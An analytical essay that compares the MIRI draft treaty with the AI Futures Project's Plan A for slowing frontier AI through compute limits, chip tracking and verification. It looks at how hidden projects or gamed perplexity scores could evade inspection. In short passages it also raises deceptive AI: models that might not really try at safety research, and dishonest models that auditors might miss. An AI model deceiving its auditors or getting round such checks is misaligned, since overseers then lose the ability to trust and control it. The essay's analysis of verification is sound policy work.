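Two groups have written full designs. The first is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from November 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades. The second is Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It would slow the research and delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not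 a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

### Who signs first

Both designs start with the United States and China. Two parties can agree on changes faster than 20 can, and these two have most of the leading AI companies and considerable influence over other countries.

The longer the agreement has to last, the more countries must join. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They expect the next country to catch up in a couple of years if the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere. Two signatories might therefore be enough for a short pause, but a ten-year pause would need nearly every country.

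Under the MIRI draft, members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while non-members would normally get none. Plan A offers other countries access to the AI systems, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In return, they would follow rules they had little real vote on. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China does not recognise it as a state, so the MIRI researchers suggest a separate arrangement like the one that lets international inspectors into Taiwan's nuclear facilities.

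A small council can still deadlock. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China each have a veto. The head of the technical body can tighten a limit in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both countries approve it. Better training methods make a fixed compute limit less effective every year, so a deadlock between the two countries would gradually weaken the treaty.

### Compute, chips and research

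The MIRI researchers would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They limit training compute instead, because inspectors can count it in advance. The unit is the floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic, and the draft sets these rules:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.
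- Any run above 10²² operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Smaller runs need no permission.

These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the maximum for a new model. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could exempt work in areas such as self-driving cars and medicine.

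The draft would also require owners to place any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared, monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At a realistic but optimistic speed, an unmonitored cluster of 16 would perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so it would take a week to reach the lower limit of 10²² operations and two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴.

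Both limits weaken as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of k each year, a model that takes C operations today will fit under a limit L after

log(C/L) / log(k) years.

Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from three to 60. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fit under the 10²⁴ limit after 4.2 years at the slow rate and after just over one year at the fast rate. The draft is a year old, and even at the slow rate, 10²⁴ operations now achieve what 3 × 10²⁴ did then. Governments that wanted the same effect today would therefore need a lower limit.

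For this reason, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI also restricts research. It covers work on making general-purpose models much stronger or cheaper to train, spreading a training run across many small sites, and improving AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited part of that work. As a precedent, the researchers cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made much nuclear research secret from the moment anyone produced it. Courts have never settled whether that law is constitutional when it covers private research.

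The researchers call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and they accept that the treaty would give up useful AI, cede the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. A government could also abuse its new powers to track researchers and monitor computing, though they think an uncontrolled race would create a greater risk of tyranny. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent, as they say many experts do, may find these drawbacks acceptable, but the treaty is much harder to justify to someone who puts it at a tenth of one per cent.

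The draft also assumes that running existing models is safe. That was reasonable in 2025, when it was not clear that AI could do much AI research. If the leading companies are now close to automating that work, as the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* think they could be, a country could obey the training limits while its existing models searched for better methods. Inspectors would then need to know what existing models were working on, as well as whether anyone was training new ones.

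### A ceiling that both countries raise

Plan A lets AI advance, but only as fast as both governments agree. They first take joint control of the supply of new chips, then locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side can audit. In the scenario, new training runs also stop for about six months in 2029.

Training resumes in the early 2030s under a capability ceiling that the two countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. Existing companies still build and sell the models. In about 2035, both countries pause when AI matches the best human experts, then use large numbers of these systems to work out how to make stronger ones safe. They resume in 2040 if they are confident in their solution.

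*AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, describes how the governments would enforce the ceiling. Some data centres would serve customers and others would do research. Nearly all the code, experiments and methods from the research centres would be public, so outside experts could look for dangerous work and the governments could agree to ban it. A company would also have less reason to look for a faster method if every competitor could use it immediately.

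Critics doubt that governments can control methods this way. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines an Indian company that publishes too little about a new technique. Rivals copy it while an overstretched American regulator is asking questions, and the technique is in use everywhere by the time anyone sees a danger. The commenter expects such a regime to slow research by no more than half. Another commenter points out that being first is valuable even if everybody can copy you a month later. According to a third, a member of the project has since agreed that most of the slowing has to come from regulation.

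Limits on hardware avoid some of these problems because chip factories are easier to detect than research ideas. One commenter proposes letting research continue but severely restricting the supply of compute, which might gain 15 to 30 years. Another proposes destroying the most advanced chip factories and the machines that equip them, and estimates that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden stock of chips would then be more valuable to whoever held it.

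| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| First members | United States and China | United States and China |
| Main limit | Training compute | Capability |
| New frontier models | None until the danger has passed | Yes, until about 2035 |
| Chips | Monitored sites for all clusters above 16 H100s | Audited data centres for nearly all chips |
| Research | Ban on work that makes general models stronger | Nearly all public, with bans on particular methods |
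| Length | Possibly decades | Until 2040, or longer if safety research needs it |
| Protection if the deal ends | Possible caps on chip production | Destruction of data centres built under the deal |

The choice between them depends largely on whether stronger AI would help with safety research before it became too dangerous to use. Plan A says it probably would. Scher and colleagues reply that early human-level systems might be unable to solve the problem, or might not be trying to. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), even Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 per cent.

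### Measuring capability

A limit on capability has an advantage over a limit on compute because it targets the danger itself. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives the example of a ban on systems that can copy themselves and spread without help. Governments would not need to keep adjusting such a ban as training became cheaper. But a determined developer could get around every definition of capability levels produced so far.

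Timing is another difficulty, because inspectors can test a model only once it exists. If the test shows that the model is too dangerous, the developer has already broken the limit. The developer may also still have the weights, and Barnett notes that nobody can prove to a rival government that every copy of a model is gone.

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web reported the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

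Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a passage one word at a time and gives the correct next word the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N. (Real models predict tokens instead of whole words.) Its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better.

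Prediction improves fairly smoothly as developers add compute, so they can estimate the score before a large training run. This would help an agreement because inspectors could refuse permission for a run likely to exceed the limit, which they cannot do with a test of finished models.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and that a limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Such training can make a model much better at mathematics or hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so companies could keep building more dangerous models without reaching the limit.

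Gaming the score could be simple. If a developer made its model spread probability more evenly across possible words, the probability of each correct word might fall from a half to a quarter, and the perplexity would double from 2 to 4. The model's first choice of word would stay the same, so it would be just as useful. An inspector with full access could undo that change, but a developer could also train the model on less of the kind of text used in the test.

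Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. This is also a problem for compute limits, because a government that relied on those estimates to set a limit just below the frontier might set it too high to stop anyone.

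Compute and perplexity can both help inspectors decide which training runs to allow, but inspectors would also need to test models on dangerous tasks, ideally several times during training. OpenAI's proposal is so far meant for companies, and a limit that only American companies adopted would leave Chinese companies free to catch up.

### Copying under an agreement

The MIRI draft deals with diffusion mainly by stopping the leader from producing anything new for followers to copy. Followers could still move closer to the existing frontier, but would have little to help them pass it, because the treaty restricts their research too.

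The agreement's compute limits would not stop distillation. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter in use, and DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time. Fine-tuning a model of that size on 6.4 billion tokens, the amount Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used for R1's worked examples, takes about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations. A company could do that without permission. Even 400 billion tokens, the highest estimate for the campaigns Anthropic reported, would take about 9 × 10²² operations, which is just within the limit for existing models, although inspectors would have to approve the run. Chinese companies could therefore use American models to narrow the gap. The technical body could leave distillation off its list of approved methods, but the list applies only to runs above 10²² operations, so companies could still distil on a smaller scale.

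Open-weight models are harder to control because people already have copies. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and had released the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty could stop people from using the released models, and try only to prevent large modifications. But 16 H100s could reach the limit of 10²³ operations in about ten weeks, so a small group could break this rule far more easily than the rule on new models.

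Plan A takes the opposite approach and helps followers catch up. In the interview Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo said other companies and countries should reach the frontier so that no single company or government controls the best AI. Catching up is less dangerous if the ceiling stops everyone at the same level. The United States would still have to give up most of its lead, and the transparency plan predicts that leading companies and much of the executive branch will object.

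Publishing methods also helps anyone who is secretly breaking the agreement. The authors guess that about 67 per cent of new algorithmic progress would leak to hidden projects under full transparency. That falls to 47 per cent if only researchers and auditors inside a secure area see the work, and to 14 per cent if those people cannot leave or communicate. They call these numbers very rough. They still prefer full transparency, because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects.

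*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* advises keeping frontier weights secret, because hidden projects could use released weights and anyone could remove the safeguards. Research centres could send out only about one megabyte of data a second, and the public could inspect all of it. Barnett puts the largest open models at about a terabyte, which would take less than 12 days to send at that speed. The speed limit would therefore do little to keep models of today's size from leaking unless someone checked the outgoing data.

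One commenter on Plan A objects that people could apply newly published techniques to open-weight models already released. The plan's defences are to slow the search for such techniques and keep nearly all chips under audit. Neither would help much if a technique needed only a few chips. The MIRI draft does better here because it tries to prevent researchers from finding and publishing the technique.

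Fast catch-up also limits how long governments can wait before signing. If a dangerous ability appeared in an American release, an open-weight Chinese model could have it three to eight months later. Under the MIRI draft, moving chips into monitored sites would take up to four months, and negotiations would have to come first. Governments that waited for clear proof of danger would probably be too late unless they could quickly stop companies from releasing weights.

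### How long, and how it ends

The MIRI researchers want the limits to last until AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest waiting for safety researchers to build a record of success over several years and agree that their methods work on superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and perhaps a single, internationally monitored project to build advanced AI. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but that governments should prepare for a longer one in case the problem is harder than expected.

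Plan A says such a halt could easily collapse within about a decade. START and New START, the treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, held for roughly three decades before Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and New START expired in 2026. As Astral Codex Ten explains, the plan also reflects worries that a hidden project would eventually succeed and that training dangerous AI would come to need so little computing power that a university's computers could do it. These are reasons to use the time well, but they do not show that 2040 is the right year. Kokotajlo accepts this and would let the pause continue if researchers had not solved the problem.

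Finke looked at eight groups of treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none gives a test for when it has achieved its purpose and should end. They mostly set out how a country can leave. For AI, Finke considered several ways of deciding when to relax the limits:

- A fixed date is easy to check, but companies could spend the last months preparing to race.
- An expert panel could judge the risk more accurately, though governments might not accept its judgement.
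- A period without AI accidents says little about stronger systems, and someone who wanted the limits to continue could cause an accident on purpose.
- A joint global project would reduce competition, but any country whose membership was essential could hold up the whole process.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement that also sets up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This plan lets governments adopt limits before they know exactly what would make AI safe. It also lets a country that wants to race wait for the date when the agreement could end.

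A member could leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events threatened that member. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement suddenly got enough chips to compete, the members could leave before that country finished building a data centre. But the notice period offers less protection against another member, which might already have data centres and only need to restart them.

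Kokotajlo expects that by the time a deal collapsed, the world might have ten or even 100 times as much compute as when it began, so the new race would be much faster. Plan A tries to prevent this by having the extra compute destroyed if the deal ends. In the scenario, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, and each country destroys its own centres before its rival can seize them. This might work in theory, but it requires both governments to put some of their most valuable property where the other's army can reach it.

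### What has to be ready beforehand

Governments do not need to choose between these designs yet, because both depend on much of the same groundwork. Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, recommends that governments start now on five tasks:

- find out where the existing AI chips are, and require new ones to report their location
- keep chip manufacturing in a few places
- develop ways to tell whether chips are training a model or only running one
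- make companies report what their models can do, especially in AI research
- have the United States and China exchange information about data centres and capabilities

Selling access to chips over the internet, instead of selling the chips to many small buyers, would also help because the hardware would stay in large data centres that inspectors could find.

The case for starting early is that some failures are much harder to reverse than others. Governments can change their minds about inspections or rebuild a broken monitoring system. Recovering chips that have spread around the world would be difficult, and Barnett considers it almost impossible to undo an algorithmic discovery or the release of a dangerous model. Training such a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few.

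The groundwork could lead to an agreement in stages. The MIRI researchers would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, while *Total research transparency would be nice* describes a Plan A that starts with a crude emergency deal, which governments later improve. Starting small makes sense because neither government is ready to accept a full treaty. But until the agreement limits training or research, companies can keep advancing and followers can keep copying them.

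## Whether compliance could be verified when know-how spreads

If AI methods spread easily, a country could sign an agreement, keep learning from others and carry on in secret. This objection is hard for supporters of an agreement to dismiss, because they argue that one country cannot usefully stop alone when its rivals will learn its methods within months.

A training method fits in a short document or an engineer's memory. Nobody can count the copies or take them back, and a government that promises to stop using a method cannot prove that it has. Muhammad Amir, a doctoral researcher at Deakin University, develops this objection in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. A nuclear weapons programme needs rare materials and visible buildings that inspectors can look for. The algorithms, data, chips and skilled people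 needed for AI are spread around the world, so Amir thinks inspectors could not check a model as they would a reactor. Each government would have to slow down while its rival might already be cheating. Amir would settle for rules that benefit each country whatever the other does, such as crisis hotlines and human control over lethal force.

The usual reply is that inspectors can verify an agreement by tracking hardware instead of ideas. A method does nothing until somebody runs it on chips, and large numbers of AI chips are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from a few factories. Nuclear inspectors similarly track uranium and plutonium, because the basic physics of the bomb has been in textbooks for decades.

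Amir is right that talent and algorithms are widespread, but chips are much less so. Barnett notes that the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centres. Amir also points out that within a year of tighter American export controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making advanced chips for Huawei's phones. The controls failed to stop Chinese production, but under an agreement inspectors would be inside the factories, and China has only a few that can make advanced chips.

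*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reviews three types of nuclear agreement and concludes that, with preparation, inspectors of AI chips could face difficulties no worse than those nuclear inspectors managed. Governments would need affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets. They would also need an initial inspection system, even an incomplete one, whose gaps they could close quickly once they had the political will.

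The nuclear comparison fails in one important respect because the compute needed for a given AI capability falls several-fold every year, unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. A hidden stock of chips that is too small to matter today could be enough in a few years if its owner learns better methods.

### Finding the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides the problem into three tasks: keeping new chips from reaching anyone outside the system, keeping known chips under control, and finding hidden ones. The first is the most manageable because so few companies make the chips, the memory and the machines that print the circuits. Barnett thinks new chips are much easier to track than those already sold. The United States has export controls, but the two countries have no joint system for tracking chips from the factory.

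For chips already sold, inspectors can start with manufacturers' and customers' records. Smuggled chips leave gaps in those records, some of which trade statistics can expose. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Analysts can make this comparison today without anyone's permission, but they can learn from it only that servers went somewhere unrecorded, not which buildings they are in.

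Satellites can find large data centers. Epoch AI's public database, *AI data centers*, uses satellite images and building permits to estimate their size and power use. Some of these sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, with their owners' announcements. The announcements did not always match the construction, which is a good reason to check declarations against satellite images.

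Pictures are much less useful for counting chips. Epoch AI's high estimate for Huawei's Horinger site is nearly four times its low estimate. An owner could keep a large undeclared cluster inside a declared site, so inspectors would have to go in and count the chips.

Small sites are also hard to spot. An H100 draws about 700 watts, or roughly 1,400 with its share of the server and cooling. A site with 10,000 of them would therefore need about 14 megawatts, as much as a large factory might use, and one with 100,000 would need 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Newer chips need less power for the same work. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, outsiders could find most facilities down to about 10,000 H100 equivalents if nobody tried to hide them, but detection gets much worse below that size. If a government tried to hide them, inspectors could not rule out sites with 10,000 to 100,000.

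Governments may also run AI chips in military data centres and refuse to let a rival inspect them. Barnett suggests that satellite images, power data and supply records could partly make up for the missing inspections, since a government would have to buy and power the tens of thousands of chips it moved into a base.

### Checking what the chips compute

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they must find out whether the chips are training a forbidden model or serving customers. Owners will not want to show them customer data or business secrets. According to Lawfare, cryptography may offer a way around this. One party runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other can confirm that the agreed program was run and the result is genuine without seeing the data.

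*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* and a related post, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, describe a system that works roughly as follows.

1. Devices on the network cables, called taps, record the traffic to and from groups of chips.
2. The owner keeps the record and gives inspectors a signed hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record.
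3. Inspectors later pick some records at random, and the owner has to put the originals into a sealed computing facility.
4. Computers there repeat the calculations and give inspectors only an agreed answer, for instance that the chips were running an approved model.

Random checks keep the work manageable. If a fraction q of the computing breaks the rules and inspectors check n random pieces, the chance that they find at least one violation is

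1 − (1 − q)^n.

If 1 per cent of the work breaches the agreement, 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding a violation. This assumes that the taps record everything and that inspectors can recognise a violation. A cheat would therefore try to bypass the taps or make training look like ordinary use.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that tapping the links between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's price. On a $10 billion site, that is under $1 million. Traffic between chips inside the building is much heavier, and Cankaya expects taps there would have to be phased in.

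Much of this equipment still has to be built. The scheme in *Verification for International AI Governance* needs special-purpose hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both countries have verified. Amodo, which develops such tools, lists further parts in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, including power monitors and a way to prove that someone has erased data. It wants to confirm that a training run uses the agreed code and data, or that the model doing a company's internal research is one that passed certain tests. Amodo is still asking governments and companies which of these claims matter most.

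According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project thinks the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one to two years to get ready. That may be realistic for a working system, but Barnett warns that the system must also withstand attacks by a state, and current methods are still prototypes and demonstrations. Each government would have to trust equipment in buildings the other controls, and the testing needed for that could easily take longer than the engineering.

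If governments had to act before then, they could switch the chips off, and inspectors could fairly easily confirm that the chips had no power. But nobody could then use the chips for anything else, so a government that signed early would bear a much higher economic cost for the same assurance.

Chinese and Western researchers have worked on these questions together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) consider how to turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims. They discuss methods based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and say that some are more mature than others. They also want the two countries to develop the tools in a way that both trust, and say that finding mutually acceptable arrangements will take more research, testing and contact with officials. The paper shows that experts from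 both countries can agree on a technical agenda, but neither government has adopted it.

### Staff, money and intelligence

Technical checks mostly cover chips that inspectors already know about, but a secret project also needs people and money. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that hundreds to thousands of experts have the skills to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip manufacturing. If several dozen of them stopped publishing and left their jobs, foreign intelligence agencies might notice. Inspectors could also interview researchers regularly, although some researchers might move to countries that refuse to take part.

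Financial investigators could look for large purchases of chips and data-centre parts. According to the same study, governments could have this monitoring ready in less than a year. However, a state can disguise its spending more easily than a company can, and a project that used chips bought years earlier would leave few new payments to find.

Whistleblowers can reveal activity that cameras would miss. A United Nations policy brief (2025) lists whistleblower protection as a type of verification, along with software records that are hard to falsify and hardware that confirms what developers did. According to the brief, companies' own reports, which existing rules rely on, cannot replace outside checks. An agreement would most need whistleblower protection in secret government programmes, but it would also be hardest to guarantee there because staff could go to prison for talking.

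*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists and ranks 28 ways to check limits on research. Some are meant to detect secret projects, others to monitor high-risk organisations or the use of declared chips, and the rest to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. The ranking is based on an informal judgement of costs and benefits, so the list is a useful starting point for governments but weak evidence that any of the methods would work against a determined state.

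A recent case shows both the value and the limits of intelligence. The Hitavada's *China’s spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that China's Ministry of State Security set up a working group under its chief to help companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips. The Times's sources were current and former officials in Asia, the United States and Europe. China has called related espionage allegations "pure fabrication". If the report is right, foreign officials discovered a secret programme run by one of the world's most capable spy agencies, but the public learned of it only after at least two years. It would also mean that the government that would have to declare China's chips has experience of hiding them.

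### How many chips could stay hidden

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could trace about 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and sales records could lead inspectors to many of the others. Plan A assumes that China would hide the remaining 1.5 per cent and use them to build the most dangerous military AI it could. According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecasters estimate that such a project would take more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage.

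Astral Codex Ten applies the 1.5 per cent figure both to all existing chips and to China's own, but these are very different amounts. If China has 15 per cent of the world's compute, hiding 1.5 per cent of the world total would mean hiding a tenth of its own chips. The plan's analysis of hidden projects uses the world total. It estimates, with 80 per cent confidence, that a well-run Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

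Chip smuggling gives some idea of how difficult the tracing would be. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025 (90 per cent range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so if the middle estimate is right, more than half left no public trace.

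If China has 15 per cent of the world's compute, those 660,000 would be about 5 per cent of the world total, over three times the share that Plan A expects to stay hidden. Plan A's figure of 98.5 per cent therefore looks optimistic for an agreement signed today. But the Chinese government may know about the smuggled chips, and could declare them if it wanted the agreement to work. The share would also shrink as the world built more chips. Plan A's scenario has about 200 million H100 equivalents by the start of 2029, and 660,000 would be only 0.3 per cent of that.

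By another measure, 1.5 per cent is a cautious assumption. It would come to three million H100 equivalents in 2029, enough to fill 30 sites of 100,000 each. If each site independently had a 90 per cent chance of escaping notice, the chance that all 30 would escape is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has only about 500,000 H100 equivalents. It would need five such sites, with a 59 per cent chance that all would escape notice. Real sites would share staff and suppliers, so one discovery might expose several.

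### When fewer chips are enough

The spread of know-how threatens an agreement most directly through training efficiency. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The formula for how fast a fixed compute limit weakens applies here too. If the compute needed falls by a factor of k each year, a fraction s of today's compute can do the work of all of it after

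ln(1/s) / ln(k) years.

With a sixfold gain each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about 15 months. After 28 months, 1.5 per cent of today's chips could do what all of them can do now. The table applies the same formula to the lowest and highest rates that Barnett cites. Its last two columns are based on a training run of 10²⁶ operations and a speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second for each H100, the optimistic figure used earlier for the MIRI draft.

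| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed falls tenfold | 1.5% of today's compute does the work of all of it | 16 H100s could match a 10²⁶ run within a year | One H100 could match it within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 46 months | 58 months | 88 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 28 months | 35 months | 54 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 12 months | 16 months | 24 months |

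The last two columns ignore memory limits, which would slow down small clusters or stop them from training large models at all. The gains may also be smaller for a small project. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A estimates that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If so, a hidden project could learn a new method and still gain little from it, because the method helps only in very large training runs.

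Even without further gains, a site small enough for inspectors to miss could train a model with as much compute as most of Anthropic's recent ones. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. At the speed assumed in the table, such a site with 10,000 H100s could perform that many operations in about four months, or eight at half that speed.

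The hidden project would still need know-how. The 10²⁶ operations do not include failed experiments, and a team without Anthropic's methods and data would get a weaker model from the same compute. But the team could get much of what it lacked by copying. Inspectors therefore cannot promise that nobody will secretly reach today's frontier. They have a better chance of preventing a secret project from going far beyond it, because that would take many more chips or much better methods.

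### Why Plan A expects more than a decade

The 28 months and the AI Futures Project's decade measure different things. After 28 months, the hidden chips could match what the world's chips can do now. To gain a decisive advantage, the hidden project would have to build AI much stronger than today's and stronger than the legal AI systems of the time. In Plan A, those legal systems keep improving until about 2035, and the two countries have far more chips to run them on.

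Methods would also improve more slowly. The sixfold rate comes from a period when companies were racing and used enormous amounts of compute for experiments. Plan A would slow that research and have most legal progress come from compute, partly because methods, unlike chips, leak to hidden projects.

A rough formula shows how much these differences could matter. Let f be the hidden project's pace of improvement as a fraction of today's pace. Let M be how many times more compute a decisive system would take, with today's methods, than all of today's chips could supply in the same time. The wait is then

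ln(M/s) / (f × ln(k)) years.

One critic expects regulation to halve the pace of research at most, and the forecasters guess that 67 per cent of new methods would leak in a fully open system. On those figures, the hidden project would learn from leaks at about a third of today's pace. Under Gan's rule that research speed rises with the square root of compute, the project's own work with 1.5 per cent of the compute would add about 12 per cent of today's pace. Together these make f about 0.46, which lengthens the 28 months to five years. If a decisive system also needs a thousand times as much compute as today's chips could supply, the wait is nearly 14 years.

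The factor of a thousand is only an illustration, and the AI Futures Project uses a more detailed model. But the calculation shows that "more than a decade" is plausible if research slows down and a decisive system is far away. The same project would need about six years if research continued at today's pace and all of it leaked, and less than four if a decisive system needed only ten times as much compute as today's chips could supply.

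AI that can do research could shorten the wait further. Barnett points out that limits on human researchers would achieve much less if existing AI systems could find better methods. A hidden project could run those systems on its own chips. Plan A's deal begins about a year before AI automates coding, and the forecasters think hidden projects would be much more worrying if the deal began later. They had different intuitions about hidden projects while writing the plan and remain very uncertain.

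The hidden chips would also wear out. One commenter guesses that most AI chips break after about five years of use, so a project that could not buy replacements would have very little hardware left after ten years. Using the chips sparingly could make them last longer. The same commenter guesses that spies would have a more than 70 per cent chance of discovering a hidden project.

Other readers think the estimate leaves out important possibilities. One comment on the AI Futures Project's blog argues that analogue computers could run today's best models on about 20 watts by the early 2030s, if laboratory examples scale up. Counting conventional chips would then do little to verify compliance. Such computers seem unlikely to arrive so soon, since new chip-making processes have historically taken decades to mature, but a deal that lasts until 2040 has to allow for them.

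Another reader doubts that auditors could detect a dishonest model by examining its internal workings, citing Anthropic research from July 2026. That research found that researchers can readily inspect less than a tenth of a model's activity, and that this part can be steered. This is a much bigger problem for rules about models' properties than for rules about how many chips a country has or whether it is using them to train models.

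A third reader questions the claim that cheating would not be worthwhile. The forecasters give a hidden project less than a 10 per cent chance of both staying secret and advancing fast enough to win. But the reader argues that China might sign and cheat simply because the deal slows the United States, in which case it would lose little even if its project never won. Whether the risk of detection would deter a government from cheating depends on how the other side could respond.

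### What the remedies cost

Governments could respond to better methods by lowering the limits. If methods became six times more efficient each year, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to 1.7 × 10²³ after one year and 2.8 × 10²² after two to keep out the same models. Lowered at the same rate, the MIRI draft's threshold for declaring a cluster, 16 H100s, would fall below a single chip after about 19 months. Inspectors would then have to deal with universities, hospitals and small companies. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that a lower threshold does not by itself weaken the monitoring of known chips, but hidden ones become much harder to find.

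Officials would also need to know how fast to lower the limits. If the true rate were sixfold a year and they planned for threefold, their limit would be twice as high as it should be after one year and eight times as high after three. The best evidence is inside the companies, which have reasons to keep it secret. An agreement would therefore need some access to the companies' methods even if it limited only compute.

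One reader on the AI Futures Project's blog considers it at least as frightening as superintelligence for the American and Chinese governments to monitor all computing in real time. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that governments could leave ordinary devices alone. The largest successful training run spread across separate sites has reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips. Plan A's forecasters estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and personal computers, which nobody could organise in secret.

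That is a good answer for now, but at a sixfold yearly gain, a run at 0.1 per cent of today's frontier scale could match today's frontier in just under four years. The share of phones and computers needed would fall below 1 per cent in about 15 months. Companies are also still publishing better ways to train across scattered sites. Governments could keep surveillance narrow for much longer if they also slowed the research.

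Limits on research address the cause of the problem. In the formula above, if a hidden project's methods improve half as fast, the project takes twice as long. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some such limits to restrain AI for more than a few months. These limits are the hardest to check, because a few people, or an AI system on an approved chip, can come up with a forbidden idea. They also burden scientists who want to study and publish freely, including many whose work has nothing to do with dangerous AI.

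Keeping new methods secret would allow legal research to continue while giving a hidden project less to copy. The AI Futures Project's leakage estimates give a rough idea of the benefit, assuming the hidden project has 1.5 per cent of today's compute and legal research runs at half speed. If that research were public, the hidden project would take about five years to match what all of today's chips can do. It would take between six and seven years if only researchers and auditors in a secure area could see the research, and 12 years if those people could not leave or communicate. Ordinary secrecy therefore adds a year or two, while the longer delay would require scientists to live in near-confinement.

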